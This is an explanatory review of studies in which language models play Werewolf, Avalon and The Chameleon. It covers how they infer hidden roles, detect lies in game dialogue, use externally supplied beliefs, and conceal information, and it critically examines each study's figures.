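DeepRole did well against people without using their chat. Language models can use that chat, in which players claim roles, accuse one another and explain their votes. An observer can apply Bayes' rule to a claim just as to any other action, but players can lie freely, so the likelihood of a claim under each role depends on how often that role lies.

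Suppose a villager in nine-player Werewolf hears someone claim to be the seer. Assume that the real seer makes this claim on the first day half the time, each of the three werewolves makes it 10% of the time, and nobody else ever does. If only one player claims the role, the claim is true with probability 0.75. If a second player claims it too, the probability falls to 0.45 for each of them, and there is a 0.10 chance that both are werewolves. The villager now also knows that at least one of the two is a werewolf, which neither claim could have shown alone. (This and the later worked examples are original calculations.)

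### Training models to identify roles

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested reinforcement fine-tuning on small language models that anyone can download. This method trains an existing model further by rewarding some of its outputs. At first, they rewarded one player in each game only for winning, and the results were erratic. In Werewolf, the average reward reached about 0.88 but ended at 0.38. In Avalon, it averaged 0.25 over the run and ended at 0.39. A player can reason well and still lose because of a teammate's mistake, so the final result is a poor measure of which statements and votes were good.

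When the model played a single role in Avalon throughout training, it improved steadily only as the Assassin. The Assassin's reward depends heavily on correctly identifying one player, Merlin.

The researchers then gave models part of a game's record and rewarded them for identifying the players' sides. In Avalon, the score was the share of sides the model got right. In Werewolf, it measured how closely the model's list of suspects matched the real werewolves.

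| Model | Avalon: before | Avalon: after | Werewolf: before | Werewolf: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-7B | – | – | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Every model improved with training. In Avalon games with five to seven players, however, calling everyone loyal would be right between 57% and 67% of the time. The untrained models therefore showed little or no skill in Avalon, and some of the trained ones did only slightly better than this baseline.

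Training helped most late in the game. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B's scores for identifying werewolves fell from 0.42 on the first day to 0.38 on the second and 0.34 on the third. After training, they rose from 0.53 to 0.68 and then 0.75. The model's Avalon results changed in a similar way, from 0.41 to 0.80 by the third mission. The untrained model apparently could not use the extra evidence, although the later Werewolf scores come only from games that lasted that long. Four repetitions of the Werewolf training produced gains of 15 to 36 percentage points.

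### Separating facts from claims

*CSP4SDG*, published in November 2025, describes a different approach that needs no training. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, converts the game's events and conversation into a list of constraints, and a separate program calculates which roles fit them. The constraints are of four kinds:

- Evidence fixes a player's role, as when a dead player's card is revealed.
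- Phenomena limit the possibilities without fixing a role. If two Fail cards come up, for example, the team must have included at least two Spies.
- Assertions are definite claims, such as "I am Percival" or "this player is evil".
- Hypotheses are weaker signs, such as a vague suspicion or a vote for a team.

The program first deletes every assignment that contradicts the evidence or phenomena. It then scores each remaining assignment *a*:

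*S*(*a*) = *w<sub>A</sub>*<sup>*n*(*a*)</sup> × (1 + Σ *w<sub>h</sub>*)

Here *n*(*a*) is the number of assertions that would be true under *a*, and *w<sub>A</sub>* is a large number. The sum adds a small weight *w<sub>h</sub>* for each hypothesis that would be true. One version sets these weights according to how much each hypothesis reduces uncertainty. Dividing each score by the total of all scores gives a joint belief.

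The formula ignores who made an assertion, which can lead to strange conclusions. In the earlier examples, a Resistance member stayed behind with C and D while A and B failed a mission, leaving five possible pairs of Spies. Suppose A and C now accuse each other, and *w<sub>A</sub>* is 10. Both accusations are true if A and C are the two Spies, so the probability of that pair rises from 0.20 to 0.76. But two Spies have little reason to accuse each other. A likelihood that took the speaker's role into account would avoid this mistake.

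The table shows the average probability that each method gave to a player's true role. The Avalon games are six-player games between people, taken from a public collection. The solver used all four kinds of constraint, and the language model, GPT-4o-mini, was given the whole conversation.

| Game and point of view | Solver | Language model | Language model given the solver's results | Random guess |
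|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avalon: outside observer | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Avalon: ordinary Resistance member | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Avalon: Percival | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Mafia: citizen | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-v3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did little better than GPT-4o-mini when playing an ordinary Resistance member, scoring between 0.15 and 0.17. A player who knew only their own role would score 0.17, so part of the problem may be how the models were prompted or how they wrote down probabilities. All of these models were out of date by late 2026.

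Most of the solver's accuracy came from facts. As an ordinary Resistance member, it scored 0.56 using only evidence and phenomena, and 0.60 with claims, suspicions and votes added. That gain came from games in which no loyal player explicitly lied about their role, which suits a method that gives assertions so much weight. Only four games included such lies, too few to show how well the solver handles them.

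The paper also scores the solver's single most probable assignment, but some of these figures are hard to trust. In Mafia, a citizen's most probable assignment scored 0.91 with facts alone. All the remaining assignments are equally probable in that case, so choosing among them at random would score 0.72 on average. The solver's tie-breaking may have favoured the right answer.

### Recognising deception in conversation

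Newer models do much better when the conversation contains many clues. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) presented 250 artificial games of five-player Avalon without special roles, a version close to The Resistance. Language models wrote the dialogue using 37 tactics, including half-truths, reverse accusations and honest mistakes.

One loyal player in each game is the Investigator. After every round, GPT-5.4 wrote an analysis from this player's point of view. It explained every other player's behaviour, first assuming that the player was loyal and then assuming that the player was a Spy. It also rated how suspicious each of them was and described what they seemed to believe. For the strongest suspects, it added what they wanted the Investigator to believe.

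By the end of the game, these analyses named both Spies in 233 of the 250 games. Mission results alone proved who the Spies were in only 12, and Saad and colleagues conclude that dialogue provided most of the evidence. That comparison probably overstates what dialogue adds, for three reasons. First, it compares a best guess from all the evidence with logical proof from the mission results. Second, GPT-5.4 wrote two analyses each time, and when both met every criterion, the model choosing between them had been given the answer and picked the one closer to it. Third, the dialogue contains clues by design, because the most skilful loyal players used only cooperative tactics, while the most skilful Spies used only opportunistic or adversarial ones.

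Saad and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 225 of the games and tested it on the other 25. Their best version named exactly the right pair in 18 games. Claude Opus 5.5 did equally well. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 16 games, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 12. The untrained Qwen3-8B was right in 12 at best. With only 25 test games, a lead of two may be luck. The researchers also trained their best version only once, and a similar version averaged 16 over three runs.

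The training transferred only partly to 20 games between people, which came from the same collection as the Avalon games in the *CSP4SDG* table. The best trained version named the right pair in 7 of them. The untrained model did so in 4 with the same prompt and in 8 with a different one. Training did improve the guesses made in each round, mainly because the models found more of the Spies.

Telling whether a particular message is a lie is harder still. *Looking Into The Past* (Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha, October 2026) tested this on 2,384 messages from these human games, 18% of them deceptive. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged each message either alone or after reading everything said before it. Reading the earlier dialogue raised its accuracy from 0.378 to 0.695, which Clay and colleagues present as a clear benefit of context.

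However, a program that called every message true would score 0.82. Adding the earlier dialogue raised balanced accuracy, which gives true and deceptive messages equal weight, only from 0.520 to 0.525, where 0.5 is chance. Together, these figures imply that Gemini recognised 79% of true messages with the dialogue, up from 30% without it, but caught 26% of deceptive ones, down from 74%. The dialogue mostly made it more likely to answer "true". Even with the dialogue, a "deceptive" verdict would raise the chance that a message was a lie from 18% to just 21%.

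An observer in Avalon would also need to know who was lying and why. Merlin may lie to avoid the Assassin, and a Spy can tell the truth to gain trust, so detecting every lie would still not reveal everyone's side.

### From better reading to better play

Zhang and colleagues tested whether thinking explicitly about roles helps models win. In Werewolf, they asked the models on the villagers' side to write down their beliefs about the other players, the effect they wanted their words to have, or both. This experiment involved no training. The table shows how often the villagers won.

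| Model | Neither | Beliefs only | Intended effect only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 32% | 33% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 16% | 17% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 12% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 19% | 21% | 21.5% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14% | 18% | 16% | 19% |

Writing down beliefs helped every model at least slightly. Planning how to influence others was riskier, because a player who persuades the group to act on a mistaken suspicion does more damage than one who is ignored. Such planning reduced Qwen3-4B's win rate from 21% to 12%.

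The researchers also trained a model to play every role on one side of complete games. Its win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, from 10% to at least 95% in nine-player Werewolf, and from almost zero to around 70% in Avalon. The model was rewarded for accurate reading, successful influence and useful events such as voting out a werewolf, but not for winning. Because these rewards were combined, the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from reading. In nine-player Werewolf, the win rate kept improving after the reading score stopped rising steadily, so other skills probably mattered too.

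The trained villagers from nine-player Werewolf then played 100 games against each of nine other models, including some they had not faced in training. They won between 72% of games (against Kimi-K2.5) and 96% (against Qwen3-4B). Across the nine opponents, their win rate correlated at 0.91 with how well they identified roles and at 0.49 with how often others followed their lead. This fits the idea that reading other players helps villagers win, but careless werewolves could also explain the stronger correlation, since they would be easier both to identify and to beat.

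In all these matches, the villagers were copies of the same model. They may have recognised one another partly by writing style, much as tournament programs did by their opening moves. Replacing some villagers with different models would test whether the others can also identify unfamiliar teammates.

### Giving Werewolf agents an external belief

Training changes a model's beliefs and behaviour together. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (July 2026), Yuan Gao and colleagues instead left the model unchanged and supplied beliefs from outside. They ran 1,080 games of nine-player Werewolf in which DeepSeek's deepseek-chat played every role.

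A separate program gave each agent a probability for every role that each other player might hold. It worked with log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of a role. After each event, it added

Δ = *w* × *d* × *c*

to the log-odds of each role. In this formula, *w* is the strength of that kind of evidence, *d* is its direction (for or against the role), and *c* is how credible the agent finds the source. Suppose an agent thinks a player is a werewolf with probability 0.40 and then hears an accusation with *w* and *d* both equal to 1. The probability rises to 0.60 if the accuser's credibility is 0.8, but only to 0.45 if it is 0.2.

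Unlike the scoring rule in *CSP4SDG*, the program thus takes into account who is speaking. Adding Δ would match Bayes' rule if *e*<sup>Δ</sup> were the true likelihood ratio, but the researchers chose the factors by hand, so the resulting probabilities may not be well calibrated. The program also keeps a separate belief about each player instead of a joint belief about all of them.

Agents with access to the belief saw a summary of it, such as the top suspects, along with advice to treat it as a subjective signal. The table shows how often the good side (everyone except the werewolves) won. The last column shows how often an agent's action targeted the player that the belief recommended.

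| Who received the belief | Games | Good side's win rate | Actions matching the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 0.205 | – |
| Everyone | 200 | 0.390 | 0.207 |
| Good side only | 150 | 0.253 | 0.370 |
| Werewolves only | 150 | 0.313 | 0.092 |
| Everyone, with a simpler update rule | 120 | 0.333 | 0.201 |
| Everyone, told to follow it when it was confident | 80 | 0.412 | 0.250 |
| Everyone, told more forcefully to follow it | 80 | 0.362 | 0.280 |
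| Everyone, with more games running at once | 100 | 0.300 | 0.284 |

The main comparison is between the first two rows, whose games used the same 200 random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices). With the belief, the good side won 58 games that it had lost without it, and lost 21 that it had won without it. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Why the cause is still unknown

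The good side won more often when only the werewolves had the belief than when only the good side had it. If the belief had worked by helping the good side find the werewolves, giving it to the good side alone should have produced most of the improvement. Gao and colleagues therefore do not attribute the improvement to the information in the belief.

The difference between those two groups, 0.313 and 0.253, is about 1.2 standard errors, so their order could easily be due to chance. The last row of the table, which repeats the main condition with more games running at once, is another reason for caution. The good side's win rate there was 0.300 instead of 0.390, although neither run recorded any model errors.

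The belief also gave the good side little information. When only the good side received it, the top suspect was a werewolf 49% of the time, compared with 37.5% for a random choice among eight other players. The average probability it assigned to being a werewolf was only 0.043 higher for real werewolves than for everyone else.

The low match of 0.207 in the main condition is partly misleading because it includes the werewolves, who already know their partners and would usually have to target them to follow the belief. When only the good side had the belief, 37% of actions matched it, compared with 9% when only the werewolves had it. Counting exact matches also misses subtler effects, such as an agent dropping a suspect or speaking more cautiously because of the belief.

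The witch's behaviour suggests that the belief made her require more certainty before using poison. The witch can poison one player per game, and a mistake kills a teammate. Without the belief, witches used the poison in 29 of the 200 games and hit a member of the good side 22 times. With it, they used the poison in 11 games and made 4 such mistakes. They poisoned 7 werewolves in both cases, so the belief seems to have prevented mostly bad decisions. But better use of poison can't explain the whole improvement, since there were 18 fewer mistakes and 37 more wins.

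The belief may have hurt the werewolves instead, perhaps by distracting them or drawing their attention to their own partners. Alternatively, the comparison group may have played unusually badly. Its instructions still referred to a belief that the researchers had removed, which may have confused the agents.

Gao and colleagues propose two tests to separate these explanations. One would give agents a shuffled belief, which looks the same but contains no useful information. If the good side still won more often, the belief's content could not be the reason. The other would give agents without a belief instructions written for them from the start. They also suggest repeating the experiment with a second model, since all the results come from one.

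### Why the researchers rejected forced following

The researchers tried telling agents more forcefully to follow the belief, since they often ignored it. In 80 paired games for each version, the match between the agents' actions and the belief rose only from 0.250 to 0.280, while the good side's win rate fell from 0.412 to 0.362. The researchers rejected the change because it brought no reliable benefit.

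They suggest that the belief was often too evenly spread across suspects to be worth following. If an agent's three main suspects have probabilities of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.38, an order to vote for the first makes the agent decide on a difference of 0.01, even when something said in the discussion is a better reason to vote for the second.

The experiment does not show that following the belief is harmful. The fall in the win rate is four games out of 80, well within chance, and the agents hardly changed their behaviour. A stricter test would have the program cast the vote whenever the belief was clear enough and leave the decision to the model otherwise.

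### Finding allies while giving away the secret

Agents can also identify an opponent correctly and still lose because of what they reveal in the process. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2025) tested this with the party game The Chameleon. All players see the same list of words, and everyone except one player, the chameleon, knows which word is secret. Each player in turn gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is. If they vote correctly, the chameleon can still win by guessing the secret word.

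A clue works like the recognition sequences in the prisoner's dilemma tournaments, except that the opponent can hear it and learn from it. A clue that is too obvious gives away the word, but if it is too vague, teammates can't recognise one another. Four copies of a model played together in each game, with 16 words on the list. Each row of the table covers 100 games.

| Model | Chameleon identified | Chameleon then guessed the word | Other players won |
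|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 96% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 91% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 92% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44% | 86% | 6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 38% | 71% | 11% |

Every model identified the chameleon more often than the 25% expected by chance, but all of them would have won more games by ignoring the secret word. If the players gave meaningless clues and all voted for the first player, they would catch the chameleon a quarter of the time. The chameleon would then guess the secret word wrongly 15 times out of 16, so the other players would win 23% of games.

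Karabag and colleagues also proved that a team can do better than this by agreeing on a strategy beforehand. Each clue rules out the same number of words, and a player who knows the secret word never rules it out. A chameleon who doesn't know the secret word may rule it out by accident and be exposed while several words are still possible. With four players and 15 words, their formula gives the team a guaranteed win rate of at least 33%.

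The first player's clue was usually enough to give away the secret word. GPT-4.1 could guess the word from that clue alone about 85% of the time, and from all the clues about 95% of the time.

Telling the models to be cryptic helped only a little. With Llama 3.1 70B, it reduced the chameleon's success at guessing the word from 86% to 68%, but the other players also caught the chameleon half as often, so their win rate rose only from 6% to 7%. Directly pushing the model's internal activity further in the direction associated with concealment reduced correct guesses to 48% and raised the other players' win rate to 11%. With Qwen3 32B, the same method raised their win rate from 11% to 18%, which is still below what meaningless clues would achieve.

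Karabag and colleagues suggest that the models misjudge how much their clues reveal to others. D-BOS explicitly estimates how each action will change an observer's belief, whereas the models had no separate tool for doing so. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may play better.

### Persuasive and compliant players

Group votes depend on how players respond to one another as well as on what each believes. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) compared models that tend to argue for their own view with models that tend to accommodate others. Its 70-question test scored 12 models from 0 (fully compliant) to 100 (fully persuasive). Scores ranged from 86.0 (GLM-4) to 94.6 (Kimi K2), so even the "compliant" models were near the persuasive end.

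Some of these models then played 72 games each of eight-player Werewolf, in random roles. The more compliant models won 54% to 57% of their games, compared with 40% to 51% for the more persuasive ones. The compliant models also identified other players' roles correctly more often (44% to 53%, against 35% to 42%). Possibly, players who listen make better use of what others have noticed. But the models also differ in many other ways, including general ability, so compliance may not explain the results.

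He and colleagues also report that compliant models are harder to detect as werewolves. They ran 20 games with each of six fixed line-ups. The werewolves won 45% of games in two line-ups where compliant models played them, and 10% in two where persuasive models did.

The werewolves' identities, which can be inferred from the published role-identification figures, weaken this conclusion. In both line-ups with the 10% result, the werewolves were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1. GPT-3.5 was years out of date by then, so poor play may explain the result as well as persuasiveness does. The two most compliant models, GLM-4 and Doubao 1.5, were the werewolves in one of the line-ups with a 45% win rate, but also in another where the werewolves won only 20%, so their success depended heavily on who else was playing.

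In another 20 games, one person played with seven models. The person's side won 7 of the 10 games in which the person was on the good side and 8 of the 10 in which the person was a werewolf. People had scored as more compliant than the models on the questionnaire, so the werewolf result fits the idea that compliant players make good werewolves. Ten games are too few to confirm this, and the werewolves may have won because the models were bad at reading a human player.
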